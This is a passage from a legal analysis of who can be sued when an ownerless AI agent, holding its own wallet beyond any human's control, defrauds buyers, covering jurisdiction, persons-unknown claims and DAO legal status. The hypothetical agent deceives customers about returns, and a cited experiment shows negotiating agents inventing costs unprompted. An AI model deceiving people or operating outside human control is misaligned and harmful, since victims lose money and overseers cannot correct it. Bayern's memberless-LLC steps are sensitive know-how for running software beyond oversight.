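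The California statute is narrow because it removes a defence without creating a claim. In a court applying it, a deployer who locked herself out of her own agent can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent, not she, committed the fraud. She can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the fraud, or that somebody else was more at fault. A model developer can make the same arguments, and the claimant still has to show that the developer did something wrong. The statute also doesn't help claimants find a deployer who is hiding. The buyers, who live in Germany, England and Texas, would first have to persuade a court to apply California law.

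### Hosts and other infrastructure companies

The Finnish and Singaporean hosts took money to run the program that cheated the buyers, and both can be found. But renting a machine to a customer is ordinary business, and the buyers have no evidence that either host knew what this customer was doing.

EU law also generally protects a host from liability for illegal material that a customer stores with it, until the host learns of the illegality and fails to act promptly. The buyers should write to the Finnish host at once, because a host that ignores a clear warning loses this protection. Even then, national law would have to make the host liable, and ignoring the letter could hardly have caused losses that came before it.

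If the Texan buyers sued a host in their home courts, the host would invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims over other people's content. Gervais and Nay say this protection is weakening. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, for instance, a federal appeals court treated the platform's recommendations as its own conduct. But TikTok's system chose what to show a particular user, while a company that rents out a machine makes no such choice and is much closer to the neutral intermediary Congress had in mind.

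The Ooki judgment shows a more realistic use for infrastructure companies. According to The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023), the order required American web hosts and domain registrars serving the DAO to take its website down. Nobody had accused these companies of wrongdoing or asked them to pay. They mattered because they could take the site down when the DAO's members would not.

### The agent

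The agent holds $400,000, but a claimant may be unable to sue it directly because most courts can give judgment only against a person or body that the law recognises. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* expects American courts to ask whether the human or company that deployed an AI authorised its conduct, rather than treat the AI as a legal person. English law takes a similar approach. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* cites a 1971 case about an automatic car park, in which the contract was between the driver and the car park's operator, and the machine was only the means of making it.

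This is a rule about legal status, which legislatures can change. Waltermann argues in *Technology and Regulation* that it is a misconception that AI systems cannot be legally responsible because they are not "real agents". The law has long recognised companies as legal persons, and they have no minds either. But companies have directors who can receive a claim and instruct lawyers. A court that let the buyers sue the agent would have to decide who speaks for it, and the California judge doubted whether Dolphin could speak for Lido.

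Claimants occasionally sue things. Chhabria's ruling mentions an earlier California case in which the defendants included internet domain names. Such a claim is about who is entitled to the thing, so it would not make the agent liable for a lie, and it could help the buyers only if they can assert rights in the wallet's contents.

### Attributing the agent's conduct to people

Gervais and Nay think existing law can handle AI agents without making them legal persons. Courts cannot observe intention directly, so they infer it from conduct, and they often attribute one actor's intention to another. A company can commit a crime because the law treats its employees' knowledge as its own. Statutes on electronic contracts already bind American businesses to deals their software made without anyone monitoring it. An AI agent's acts can likewise count as the acts of whoever deployed it. The more freedom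 a deployer gives the agent, the more of the risk she bears, just as an employer who tells a salesman to get the best price he can bears the risk of how he does it.

They support this with an experiment in which two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents regularly invented budget limits and costs without being told to. If agents normally do this, a deployer will struggle to argue that she could not have foreseen her agent misstating its results. The evidence is suggestive at best, because bluffing over a price is quite different from lying to customers about returns. Gervais and Nay also acknowledge that the setting was artificial, and they left most of the design, running and first evaluation of the experiment to an AI coding tool.

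Their approach does work fairly well for a deployer who can no longer control her agent, because it focuses on the decision to release the agent rather than the moment of harm. They develop the point for criminal recklessness, which requires knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, but it carries over to negligence. A court can ask whether a deployer acted reasonably when she deliberately put the keys beyond her own reach. The California court that decided *Sarcuni* was unimpressed by founders who had given up control to avoid liability. The same reasoning may extend to an agent's offspring if someone launched the parent with instructions to earn money and multiply, since that person planned for the offspring.

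Other writers doubt that responsibility can be assigned so clearly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which examines how ordinary people assign blame for harm involving AI, describes a "dense causal web" of contributors from which the legal system has to choose. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, still list AI liability among the unsolved problems. Hu and Rong go further, claiming that accountability disappears through the layers of infrastructure.

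Courts have experience with cases where the cause of harm is hard to establish. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares the problem to medical malpractice, where judges decide cases even when it is uncertain what difference a treatment made to a patient's recovery. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) calls AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and would hold the people who use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. Under such standards, a claimant would not need to find anyone who intended the lie. Claimants can also sue without finding everyone involved, as Samuels could sue three investors for his whole loss and leave them to recover contributions from the other partners.

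Having many contributors is a manageable problem, provided that they are known and at least one of them did something wrong. With an ownerless agent, the person most responsible is missing, and the people who can be found did little or nothing wrong. Gervais and Nay write throughout of "identifiable human principals" and have no substitute for one who cannot be identified. Their comparison with animals has the same gap, since the owner of a dangerous dog pays for its bites but nobody pays for the bite of a wild fox. They note that AI systems, unlike animals, are engineered by someone, but the victim still has to find out who it was.

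Their case against legal personhood is also weaker here than usual. They object that a court could not meaningfully fine an AI or obtain compensation from it, and that its financial liability ultimately falls on its developer or deployer anyway. Neither objection clearly holds for an agent with $400,000 that only it can spend. Their suggestions of compulsory insurance and pooled compensation funds are more promising, because a fund can pay a victim who never learns who was behind the agent. The most likely contributors to such a fund are the model developers and hosts whom the victim cannot successfully sue.

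### Who remains in the worked case

| Candidate | Possible claim | Position on the known facts |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown releaser | Deceit, breach of contract | Strong claim, no name |
| Token holders or voters | Partners' liability for the business's debts | No token, vote or second participant has come to light |
| Open-source programmers | Breach of a duty to users | Unsettled law, and a poor fit with fraud |
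| The model's developer | Defective product, negligence | The EU directive does not cover this loss; no evidence of carelessness |
| The Finnish and Singaporean hosts | Helping the fraud, or ignoring a warning | No evidence that either knew |
| The agent | Deceit, breach of contract | Has the money, but most courts cannot treat it as a party |

The unknown releaser is the only person whom the buyers can plausibly hold liable for the full $300,000. The buyers should also ask both hosts for the customer's records and ask the stablecoin issuer to freeze $180,000 held in the wallet, if it can. On present evidence, none of these companies owes the buyers compensation. If tracing the wallet's payments identifies someone who has been taking a share of the agent's earnings, that person becomes the buyers' best defendant.

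## Finding a court that can hear the claim

The buyers cannot start in the usual place, the defendant's home court, because they don't know where the releaser lives.

English courts also have power over anyone who receives the court papers while in England, even on a brief visit. That doesn't help against an unidentified deployer either, so the buyers need a court that will accept some other link between its country and the dispute.

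### Substitutes for the defendant's home

In November 2025, experts at the HCCH discussed which traditional links still work for disputes over digital tokens. HCCH's *Experts' Group on Digital Tokens* (2026) lists five, plus a sixth that one participant suggested.

| Connecting factor | Doubt the experts recorded | The worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's location | Impractical where people use pseudonyms | Unknown |
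| Custodian's or other intermediary's location | None | No custodian; the stablecoin issuer comes closest |
| Asset's location | Hard to determine | Copies of the ledger everywhere |
| Place of damage | None | Germany, England and Texas, if a buyer's loss occurs where the buyer is |
| Location of the person who controls the asset | Countries define control differently | Unknown, and there may be nobody |
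| Claimant's home | Suggested by one participant only | Germany, England and Texas |

One expert observed that claimants who find a custodian, such as an exchange, may never need to argue about where the tokens are. But the agent holds its own private key, so its tokens have no custodian. The stablecoin issuer had no part in the fraud, and a court's power over the issuer does not extend to whoever cheated the buyers.

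The place of damage is harder to identify when somebody loses digital tokens than when somebody breaks a leg. If a buyer in Munich sends tokens recorded on thousands of computers, only the buyer is clearly in Munich. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kronhofer v Maier* (2004) that this kind of link is too weak. An Austrian investor had lost money held in an account in Germany, and the financial effect on him at home did not give the Austrian courts jurisdiction.

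To decide which law applies to bitcoin, the experts also considered links to the holder of the private key and the last identified user. A court could use the same links to decide whether to hear a case. Neither link works well for an ownerless agent, since there may be no person who holds its key and the last identified user could be another victim.

The claimant's home is the only link to a country that an ownerless agent cannot remove. Basing jurisdiction on it is unfair to ordinary defendants, since anyone who sells online could be sued wherever a customer lives, but a seller who has deliberately hidden has little ground to object. French law already lets French nationals sue foreigners in France based on their own nationality, although EU law forbids this against defendants who live in other member states.

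One expert thought domestic courts were adapting well with tools they had developed for the internet, while another wanted a rule for locating tokens because courts were reaching inconsistent results. The expert group met twice more in 2026 and, according to HCCH, has not decided whether new rules are needed. The buyers therefore depend on national law and, in Germany, on EU law.

### Suing "persons unknown" in England

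In England a claimant can start a case against an unnamed defendant by describing them in the claim form, for example as the person who controls a particular wallet. The claimant usually asks a judge for urgent orders without telling the other side.

Because the defendant is probably abroad, the claimant also needs permission to serve the papers outside England. The Law Commission sets out three conditions. The claimant needs a good arguable case that the claim fits a "gateway", one of a list of accepted links between a dispute and England. There must also be a serious issue to try, and England must be the proper place to try it. The gateways date from the mid-nineteenth century, when cross-border disputes were typically over shipments of goods and the parties usually knew each other.

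The claimant still has to serve the court papers on somebody. Judges have allowed service by WhatsApp, by Facebook Messenger and by non-fungible token (NFT), a one-of-a-kind blockchain token. The claimant sends the NFT, which links to the court documents, to the wallet that received the stolen assets, where anyone watching the wallet can see it arrive.

Three early cases shaped this practice. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), fraudsters persuaded a company and its director to put bitcoin into fake token launches. In *Fetch.ai v Persons Unknown* (2021), hackers got into accounts at the exchange Binance and sold the tokens in them for far less than they were worth. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2022), the victim sent stablecoins to a fake trading site, which makes it the closest of the three to the worked case. It was also the first English case to allow service by NFT.

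According to the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, all three judges treated the tokens as located where their owner lived, at least for the purpose of an urgent application. *Ion Science* referred to the owner's "domicile", a person's permanent legal home, but the Bar Council thinks later cases rightly prefer habitual residence, the place where the owner actually lives. On this approach, a resident of Leeds who loses bitcoin to a thief has lost something located in England, and an English court can hear the claim wherever the thief is.

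In *Ion Science*, the court also held that the wrongful acts took place in England. The false statements were made there, the funds were sent from there, and the director gave the fraudsters remote access to a computer there. The Bar Council finds very little reasoning behind that conclusion and asks what would happen if the victim had been abroad and the computer in England. In *Mooij v Persons Unknown* (2023), the judge relied on English names, the English language and some English telephone numbers to infer tentatively that contracts were made in England. An AI agent could easily produce all three without anyone involved having been there.

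These decisions are weaker precedents than they look because the judges heard only one side and, as the Bar Council notes, had to decide only whether the claimant had an arguable case. Later stages are harder for claimants. D'Aloia's claim against Bitkub, a Thai exchange, failed at trial in 2024 because his evidence did not show that his stablecoins had reached the Bitkub wallet.

### If there is no person to serve

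A claim against persons unknown assumes that at least one person exists. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue the unidentified driver who had hit her car and driven off. Claimants can sue people they cannot name but can locate, such as the squatters in a particular building, but this claimant had no way to find the driver and serve the claim.

Court papers can be sent to a wallet address, much as they can be left at a building occupied by unnamed squatters. If a hidden deployer has the private key, there is a fair chance they will see papers sent to the wallet as an NFT. If nobody has the key, "the person who controls the wallet" describes no one. The agent might read the papers and even reply, but that would not make it a party that English law recognises.

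The buyers can reduce this risk by also describing the defendant as the person who released the agent, and by sending a second NFT to the blockchain address that created its smart contract. Somebody released it, even if that person has since lost the key. This would not work for an agent that another agent started without human involvement. At the urgent stage a judge would probably let the buyers proceed anyway, because what they know is consistent with a hidden deployer and the hosts' records might show whether one exists. A final judgment against a person who may not exist would be much harder to get.

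*Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Before State Courts* (Guillaume, 2024) describes similar trouble with DAOs that exist only as code. The same DAO may be able to appear in one country's courts but not another's, and pseudonyms make it hard to serve papers on anyone.

Many civil-law countries, whose legal systems rest on comprehensive codes, would not let the buyers sue an unidentified defendant. The Hague experts acknowledged that claims against persons unknown are possible in some common-law countries but not everywhere. German procedure, for instance, requires a claim to identify the parties. Otherwise, a judge can't check that the defendant has had a chance to respond, and a bailiff can't tell whose property to seize. German fraud victims can start with a criminal complaint instead, because prosecutors can investigate an unknown suspect and a victim's lawyer can usually ask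 to see the file.

### European and American alternatives

EU law can allow a claim against a defendant whose name is known but whose address is not. In *G v de Visser* (2012), a German woman sued over photographs of her on a website, and post sent to its owner's Dutch addresses was returned. The Court of Justice held that a German court could apply the EU's place-of-damage rule to a defendant who was probably an EU citizen, unless it had firm evidence that he lived outside the EU. The case could also go ahead after a diligent search for him and then a public notice.

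Consumers have a better option because they can sue a business in their home courts, even if it is outside the EU, as long as it directed its trade at their country. But under either rule, the claimant must still say who the defendant is. De Visser's name and probable nationality were known, while the releaser's are not.

American courts often accept claims against "John Doe", but the Constitution requires the defendant to have their own link with the state where the court sits. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the claimant cannot be the only link. In *In re Doe* (2014), a company asked a Texas court to make Google identify an anonymous blogger it planned to sue. The Texas Supreme Court held that a court could not order this pre-suit questioning unless it had jurisdiction over the blogger, so the company needed to know about his link with Texas before it could learn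 who he was.

American courts can also base jurisdiction on a thing (jurisdiction *in rem*), so a claimant does not need to find its owner. For example, a federal statute lets trademark holders sue a domain name when they cannot find or sue its owner. They bring the case in the district of the company that registered the name. English law allows similar claims against ships but has no equivalent for crypto wallets.

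One of the Hague experts expected jurisdiction over property to become much more important for tokens, because so many defendants will be impossible to identify. It would also suit ownerless agents, but a court must first decide that the property is within its territory. Congress settled that question for domain names with a statute that locates them through their registrar, but an ether holding has no registrar. The claim must also concern the property, because the Supreme Court held in *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977) that a state cannot hear an unrelated dispute merely because the defendant owns something there. A plain claim for deceit would therefore be a poor fit for this kind of jurisdiction.

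### The Law Commission's reading of the English gateways

The Law Commission thinks English judges have helped crypto victims but made the law less consistent in the process. In June 2025 it proposed how judges should interpret the existing gateways for property and tort claims.

The property gateways cover claims about property in England, because the court where an object is located is usually best placed to order someone to hand it over. The Law Commission therefore treats a token as located wherever someone can effectively deal with it when the claim begins. *Law Commission’s Consultation Paper on Digital Assets/ETDs and PIL*, a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law, gives the location of a person with access to the private key as an example.

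The Bar Council's and the Law Commission's readings of the cases can lead to opposite results in an ordinary theft. Suppose someone in Manila steals a Londoner's bitcoin. On the Bar Council's reading, the bitcoin was in England when the thief took it, so the owner can sue there. On the Law Commission's reading, it is in Manila by the time the owner sues, so its location no longer supports a claim in England. The Law Commission has the better argument in principle, because a court in Manila could make the thief return the bitcoin. But the Bar Council's approach gives the victim of an ownerless agent a court, whereas the Law Commission's may depend on locating a person who is unknown or does not exist.

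Global Digital Finance, an association of crypto businesses, warns in its *Response to the Call for Evidence* (2025) that parties might move tokens just before a claim begins to get the court they prefer. It suggests determining location as of the time of the misappropriation instead. The concern is stronger when an agent can move its key or its assets within minutes.

The tort gateway covers damage suffered in England. If the wrong involves something with a location, such as a device that stores a private key, the Law Commission looks at where that thing was. Otherwise it looks at where the victim was at the time of the loss, regardless of where the victim lives. A Texan who paid the agent while visiting London might therefore pass this test, but a Londoner who paid it while visiting Lisbon would have trouble. EAPIL notes an exception that could help the Londoner, since the Law Commission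 accepts that a victim may suffer the consequences of losing a token somewhere other than where they were at the time.

When someone has lost access to an online account they could have used from anywhere, and no place stands out, the Law Commission falls back on the defendant's home court "where this is possible". Victims of an ownerless agent can't use this fallback because the agent has no identifiable deployer to sue.

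Some stakeholders want a new gateway for tokens that someone can control from England. It would give clearer authority, but it would help the buyers only if they could show that someone in England controls the wallet. EAPIL is not sure that judges will adopt the Law Commission's narrower readings, so the earlier cases remain useful to claimants for now.

### An order for information without a defendant

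English courts will generally order an outsider, such as an exchange, to provide information only in support of a claim that the victim has started, or intends to start, in England. Stevens & Bolton's *Empowering crypto fraud victims* explains the existing gateway for such orders, but the gateway does not remove this requirement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that crypto victims may not know where they will sue.

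The Law Commission proposes a "free-standing" information order that would not depend on a claim in England. In its consultation questions, the Law Commission (2025) sets out four conditions, all of which an applicant would have to meet:

1. There has clearly been wrongdoing, and the potential case is more than barely arguable. The judge need not think it has a better than 50% chance of success.
2. The applicant needs the information to bring a claim or seek other legitimate redress.
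3. There is no other court in which the applicant could reasonably ask for the order.
4. The case has a connection to England and Wales, such as the applicant's habitual residence, domicile or nationality.

This would suit ownerless agents better than a claim against persons unknown. The applicant has to show that someone or something did wrong, but does not have to serve papers on a defendant. If the records show that nobody runs the agent, the applicant can stop looking for a deployer and concentrate on the assets. The words "other legitimate redress" seem wide enough to cover that.

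EAPIL points out that the third condition will tend to steer these orders towards exchanges in countries with strict confidentiality laws, because an applicant who can get the information locally doesn't qualify. An exchange in such a country may have to choose between disobeying an English court and breaking the law at home. Global Digital Finance expects firms with no British presence to ignore the orders, particularly where they conflict with bank secrecy or data protection rules.

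The association suggests paying firms' costs and protecting those that disclose in good faith. An English rule could protect an exchange from its customers' claims in England, but not from prosecutors in its own country. A judge could first ask the exchange about local law, then refuse or narrow the order if complying would be a crime. That would be fairer to the exchange, though some victims would still get nothing. Exchanges with a British office are more likely to comply, because they risk punishment for contempt of court and trouble with their regulator.

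The consultation closed in September 2025, and the Law Commission planned to publish its final report in 2026. The Commission favours legislation but, according to EAPIL, thinks judges could probably develop the power themselves.

### Which buyers have the surest court

The English buyers, who lost $100,000, are in the best position. They can sue persons unknown in the High Court now and ask to serve the papers by NFT. Courts have placed both the tokens and the loss where the owner lived, and the Law Commission's reading of the tort gateway also covers anyone who was in England when they paid. Those who bought as consumers can also use the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982, which lets them sue a foreign business in their home courts if it directed its activities at the UK.

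The German buyers lost the most, $150,000, but cannot easily start a case because they have no defendant to name and *Kronhofer* makes it uncertain whether their loss occurred in Germany. If someone identifies the releaser, those who bought as consumers will have a firm right to sue at home, provided the agent aimed its service at Germany. A German-language website would be good evidence of that.

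The Texan buyers could file against John Doe, but they would have to show that the releaser had a link with Texas other than the buyers' purchases. A smart contract open to the whole world probably isn't enough. They could instead try a claim against the wallet's contents, if they found an American court willing to treat the tokens as located in its territory.

The buyers may also be able to get information without bringing a full claim. US federal courts can order people and companies within their districts to produce evidence for foreign proceedings that a claimant reasonably expects to bring, so the English and German buyers could use this to get evidence from an American exchange. Singapore's High Court granted orders against unknown crypto thieves in *CLM v CLN* (2022), and might also order the Singaporean host to identify its customer. But an easy application in Singapore would make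 it harder to get the Law Commission's proposed order against that host in London.

The German and Texan buyers can't simply join the English case, because each claim needs its own link with England. It would make sense for the English buyers to apply first and ask the court's permission to share with the others whatever the exchanges and hosts disclose. With only $100,000 at stake, the buyers should agree how to split the legal costs before they start.

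## Deciding which law says whether the agent has legal status

The agent has the money, but in most courts the buyers cannot sue it unless it has legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, sue and owe debts in its own name. Legal personality always comes from a country's law, and countries differ over what should have it. A court therefore has to choose which country's law applies before it can say whether the agent has legal status.

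A mistake about which law determines legal status can make a judgment void. In *Lazard Brothers v Midland Bank* (1933), Lazard had won an English judgment against a Moscow bank and tried to collect it from money that Midland owed that bank. The House of Lords held that Russian law determined whether the Moscow bank existed. Soviet decrees had abolished the bank before Lazard sued, so the judgment was void.

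The law governing an organisation also decides who can act for it and who owes its debts, as in Article 155 of Switzerland's *Federal Act on Private International Law (PILA)* (1987; English translation at droit-bilingue.ch). Who owes the debts matters most to the buyers, because a law that gave the agent legal status might also shield whoever is behind it from liability for its debts.

### Place of incorporation and real seat

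Courts in England, the United States and Switzerland apply the law of the place where a company is incorporated, wherever it does business. Founders like this rule because they can choose the law and rely on it. Under the competing real seat theory, courts apply the law of the place from which people actually run the company. This protects local creditors and employees from founders who incorporate abroad to find a lenient law.

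The choice of theory can determine whether a company's owners are liable for its debts. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about a company founded in Switzerland but run from Germany. The court applied German law because the company's real seat was in Germany. The company had not been formed as German law requires, so the court treated it as a partnership, which made its owners liable. German courts do apply the law of the place of incorporation to companies from other EU states, as EU law requires, and to American companies, under a 1954 treaty. Max-EuP 2012's *Company Law (International)* describes a justice ministry draft that would have put the incorporation theory into German statute, but the draft never became law.

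A DAO that never registered has no place of incorporation, and it has a real seat only if a few people run it from one place. If five founders in Berlin hold the administrator keys, the seat is in Berlin and German law would probably make them partners. A DAO whose thousands of token holders vote online from dozens of countries has no real seat. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, by the German law firm ADVANT Beiten, concludes that a court should then apply the law of its own country. That is convenient for the judge, but it means the same DAO could be a partnership in one country and have no legal status in another.

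### An unregistered DAO in a Swiss court

Florence Guillaume and Sven Riva, of the University of Neuchâtel, have applied these rules to unregistered DAOs in more detail than most. The Swiss statute is a good test case because it defines companies broadly and provides two ways to find a governing law.

Riva (2020), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) in the Swiss Legal Order*, separates regulated DAOs, which their founders set up under a state's company law, from "maverick" DAOs, which exist only through their code. Vermont, for example, lets a DAO register as a type of limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners normally don't have to pay its debts. A Swiss court would automatically recognise a properly formed Vermont company. Maverick DAOs are the difficult cases, and Guillaume says they are the vast majority.

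The court first asks whether the DAO counts as a company for the purpose of choosing a law. Article 150, in the translation on droit-bilingue.ch, covers "any organised association of persons and any organised unit of assets". The body needs an internal structure that serves some goal, and outsiders must be able to recognise it as a unit. Majority voting and the ability to carry on after a member leaves both help. Switzerland's highest court has rejected bodies that lacked "institutionalized management". The body doesn't need legal personality at this stage or a resemblance to any Swiss type of company.

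Riva applied this test to three maverick DAOs and found that each was an organised association of persons. One was The DAO, an investment fund that started on Ethereum in 2016. Its roughly 10,000 token holders voted on which projects to fund, and any outsider could see that projects got no money without a majority. The others were the Aragon Network, where token holders act as jurors in online disputes, and dxDAO, whose members govern a trading platform.

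The court then turns to Article 154, which droit-bilingue.ch also translates. A company falls under the law of the state under which it is organised, if it meets any publicity or registration requirements of that law. A maverick DAO fails this test because its founders did not organise it under any state's law. The fallback is the law of the state from which people in fact administer it. Courts identify that state by considering where the directors meet, where the members hold their general assembly, where the accounts are kept and where the clients live. The DAO had no directors, and its anonymous members never met in person. Riva concludes that its members administered it "online", and therefore not from any state.

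Weak ties to a country make no difference to which law applies. The board of a Swiss association could stop a proposal before Aragon's token holders voted on it, but had no other power over the network. A Gibraltar company launched dxDAO and then cut ties with it. Guillaume and Riva (2023), in *Blockchain Dispute Resolution for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, add that The DAO had a Swiss company to act for it in the physical world, but that the company did not make the strategic decisions. They accept some exceptions. NEDAO admits only certified residents of the canton of Neuchâtel, so its members can fairly be said to run it from there. If a DAO's founders have kept some control through a foundation, the DAO's administration may be at the foundation's seat.

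Most maverick DAOs therefore count as companies for which no governing law can be found, which Guillaume and Riva call "lawless" companies. They do not legally exist in Switzerland, so they cannot sue, own anything or owe anything there.

Creditors may do better if the DAO is too loosely organised to count as a company. Article 150 treats a loose partnership as a contract between its members. The court applies the law the members chose for that contract, perhaps in the code itself, or, if they chose none, the law most closely connected with it. If that is Swiss law, a creditor can demand the whole debt from any one member, much as in the California cases. Guillaume considers this unjust, particularly for people who received voting tokens in a giveaway and may not know they are members.

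### Treating code as the governing law

Riva proposes reading two words in Article 154 more broadly. "Law" would include a DAO's code, and "state" would include the online space where the code operates. A maverick DAO would then be organised under its own code, and Swiss courts could recognise it as a foreign company without new legislation. He justifies this reading by "functional equivalence", the principle that a digital system can satisfy a legal requirement if it protects the same interests. The United Nations has used this principle in model laws on electronic commerce and electronic signatures.

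The proposal would let people who deal with a DAO hold it to its contracts, and it would give the court a party to the case. The usual safeguards against foreign law would still apply, so a judge could reject a rule in the code that violated Swiss public policy. She could also apply Swiss company law to a DAO that had misled its customers into thinking it was Swiss.

But Riva accepts that a maverick DAO would be validly constituted "by the simple fact of existing", and a requirement that every DAO meets protects nobody. Company registers exist partly so that outsiders can find a company's address and representatives. Public code may show more than a register about a DAO's treasury and voting rules, but it normally gives no address for sending a claim. So even if the test is functional equivalence, code does only part of what registration does.

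Code also leaves most of the questions in Article 155 open. It may specify how many votes release a payment, but it is unlikely to specify who pays when the treasury is empty. If the programmers did include a rule that members never owe anything, the members would seem to get limited liability without giving creditors any of the safeguards that legislatures ask for in return. Guillaume and Riva themselves quote the principle that private agreements cannot create legal personality, and add that limited liability must also come from the law. Writing the agreement in code does not seem to change that.

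Courts have also been reluctant to treat rules that no state has made as law. In November 2022 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that parties could not choose to have their contract governed by a set of principles drafted by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law. It reasoned that the EU's Rome I Regulation on contracts allows parties to choose only a state's law. *The Conforama Judgement of the French Cour de cassation* describes this as the prevailing view.

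In February 2026 the same court overturned a judgment that had used Jewish law to wind up a joint investment in a summer resort in Normandy. EAPIL's *French Supreme Court Rules Rome I Forbids Application of Religious Law* (2026) criticises that decision, arguing that people may write non-state rules into a contract as terms if those terms respect the mandatory rules of the state whose law governs the contract. On this view a DAO's code can bind its members as a contract, but would not oblige outsiders to accept the DAO as a legal person. The French rulings are only an analogy, since Rome I does not cover company law and Switzerland is outside the EU.

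A closer English case is *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim (No 3)* (1991), in which the House of Lords had to decide whether an organisation that a group of Arab states had founded by treaty could sue in England. The fund could sue because the United Arab Emirates had given it legal personality under UAE law. The treaty alone was not enough, because Parliament had not made it part of English law. If a treaty between governments cannot create a legal person in England without the backing of some state's law, a smart contract is very unlikely to do so.

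### What other scholars propose

LexTech Institute's *Do DAOs exist in Switzerland?* (2022), which supports Riva's proposal, describes two rival Swiss views. Some authors try to fit maverick DAOs into an existing form, such as a company limited by shares or an investment company. But Swiss companies limited by shares must be on the register, and maverick DAOs are not. Other authors think maverick DAOs can only be simple partnerships, which at least gives creditors someone to sue.

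Gerald Mäsch of the University of Münster would abandon the company rules altogether. He proposes that if a DAO's founders have not chosen a law, the court should apply the law with which the DAO has the most significant relationship (Arnold, Eick and Hornung, 2020, *Conference Report*). This approach goes back to the nineteenth-century jurist Savigny. It seems better than Riva's proposal because it gives the judge a complete legal system, including rules on debts and representation. But the outcome is hard to predict. If a DAO has members in forty countries, its connection to one may be only slightly closer than its connection to the next, and two judges could easily disagree about which law applies.

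Guillaume and Riva knew of no state that recognised maverick DAOs. Guillaume (2025), in *Notion of DAO*, concludes that states need to reform their company law significantly to accommodate DAOs. De la Roche Wills (2026), in a review for the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, describes the commission's work on DAOs as exploratory.

### An agent without members

Guillaume and Riva imagine that digital companies will reach their "ultimate stage" when AI lets a company run itself, but their legal analysis depends on the entity having members. Riva defines a DAO as something through which "a network of participants" manages resources, and an ownerless agent may have no participants. If so, it cannot be an association of persons and could qualify under Article 150 only as an organised unit of assets.

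An entity can fall into this category without having members or shareholders. A foundation, the standard example, has only assets set aside for a purpose and people who look after them. According to teaching slides from the University of Zurich, Swiss lawyers typically classified trusts the same way from 1989 until mid-2007, when a Hague convention on trusts took effect in Switzerland.

Riva lists three further conditions for organised assets: an administrator must manage them, they must be separate from the administrator's own property, and they must have a purpose. The wallet in the worked case arguably has a purpose, to make money from trading services. Whether the other conditions are met depends on who has the private key. If a hidden deployer has it, the $400,000 may simply be the deployer's own money. If nobody has it, the money is separate from everyone's property, but only the agent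 manages it.

A Swiss judge would probably find that the wallet has no administrator in law, even though the agent manages it in practice. The agent pays for the machines and decides what to sell, but an administrator normally owes duties to somebody, and a court or supervisory authority can replace one who breaches them. Software cannot owe duties until the law gives it some status, and the court is still trying to determine whether it has any.

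Even if the judge disagreed, the agent would face the same problem as a maverick DAO under Article 154, and treating its code as law would help it even less than it would help the DAO. A programmer can read a DAO's smart contracts and explain to a judge how many votes it takes to release a payment. An agent's decisions come mainly from its model's weights, which contain no readable rule about who may act for the agent or who owes its debts. Thousands of unrelated people may be running the same weights. The smart contract in the worked case deals only with sales, so it does not supply these rules either. A court also cannot rely on a contract between members, because the agent has none.

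German scholars disagree about whether to look for a separate law to govern an AI's legal capacity. Dornis (2023) argues against this in *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationaler Vertragsschluss*, on the grounds that AI systems are autonomous only in a technical sense, act within limits that their human users set and have no legal capacity. In his view, using one is a way of making a contract, so the law governing the contract covers it. This approach works well if the agent has a hidden deployer, who is its user even if nobody knows their name, but it is less helpful if the agent's last human user disappeared several software generations ago.

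Stefan Arnold, also of the University of Münster, addresses that possibility. Arnold and colleagues report that he would attribute a machine's acts to a human as long as the machine merely carries out that human's will. For an AI that has gone beyond this, he finds no answer in Rome I and turns to national rules, chiefly Article 5(2) of the introductory act to the German civil code, which subjects stateless people to the law of the place where they habitually live. The comparison is ingenious, but an agent that only rents machines doesn't live anywhere.

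### Memberless companies and algorithmic entities

All of this becomes much easier if somebody registers a company for the agent. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how to do it with an ordinary LLC:

1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement, the LLC's private rulebook, provides that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers money and the program to the LLC.
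4. The person resigns, and leaves the company without any members.

The last step is controversial. Many American states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override such rules, and that if it cannot, two LLCs could own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, replies that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts would not accept a permanently memberless company.

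Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thinks the danger does not depend on how that argument is resolved. His paper *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) uses its title to mean legal entities with no human controllers. A company can have a human member on paper while a program makes every decision, and LoPucki argues that most types of company in most countries can lawfully operate this way. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, so if one state banned control by algorithms, companies could move to another. LoPucki expects criminals to benefit most, because the threat of prison does not deter a program.

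He may be right about the criminals, but the victims of an agent with a registered company would be better off than the buyers in the worked case. They would have a defendant with a governing law, and in the United States the company would need a registered agent to accept court papers. An English court would probably recognise the company even if it had no human members, provided the law of the place of incorporation allowed that. In *Bumper Development v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1991), the Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple claim a bronze idol in London, through a human representative, because the temple was a legal person under Indian law, even though it would not have been one under English law.

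Bayern and LoPucki therefore show that existing company law can accommodate an agent if a human files the paperwork. They do not show that an agent has legal status without that filing, which a fraudster has good reason to avoid.

### The worked case in Switzerland, Germany and England

The buyers should search company registers before arguing about theory, because the releaser may have formed a company for the agent. Suppose they find no such company, and some of the agent's money passes through a Swiss exchange, which gives a Swiss court a reason to hear the case. If nobody runs the agent, the results are as follows.

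| Court | Search for a governing law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
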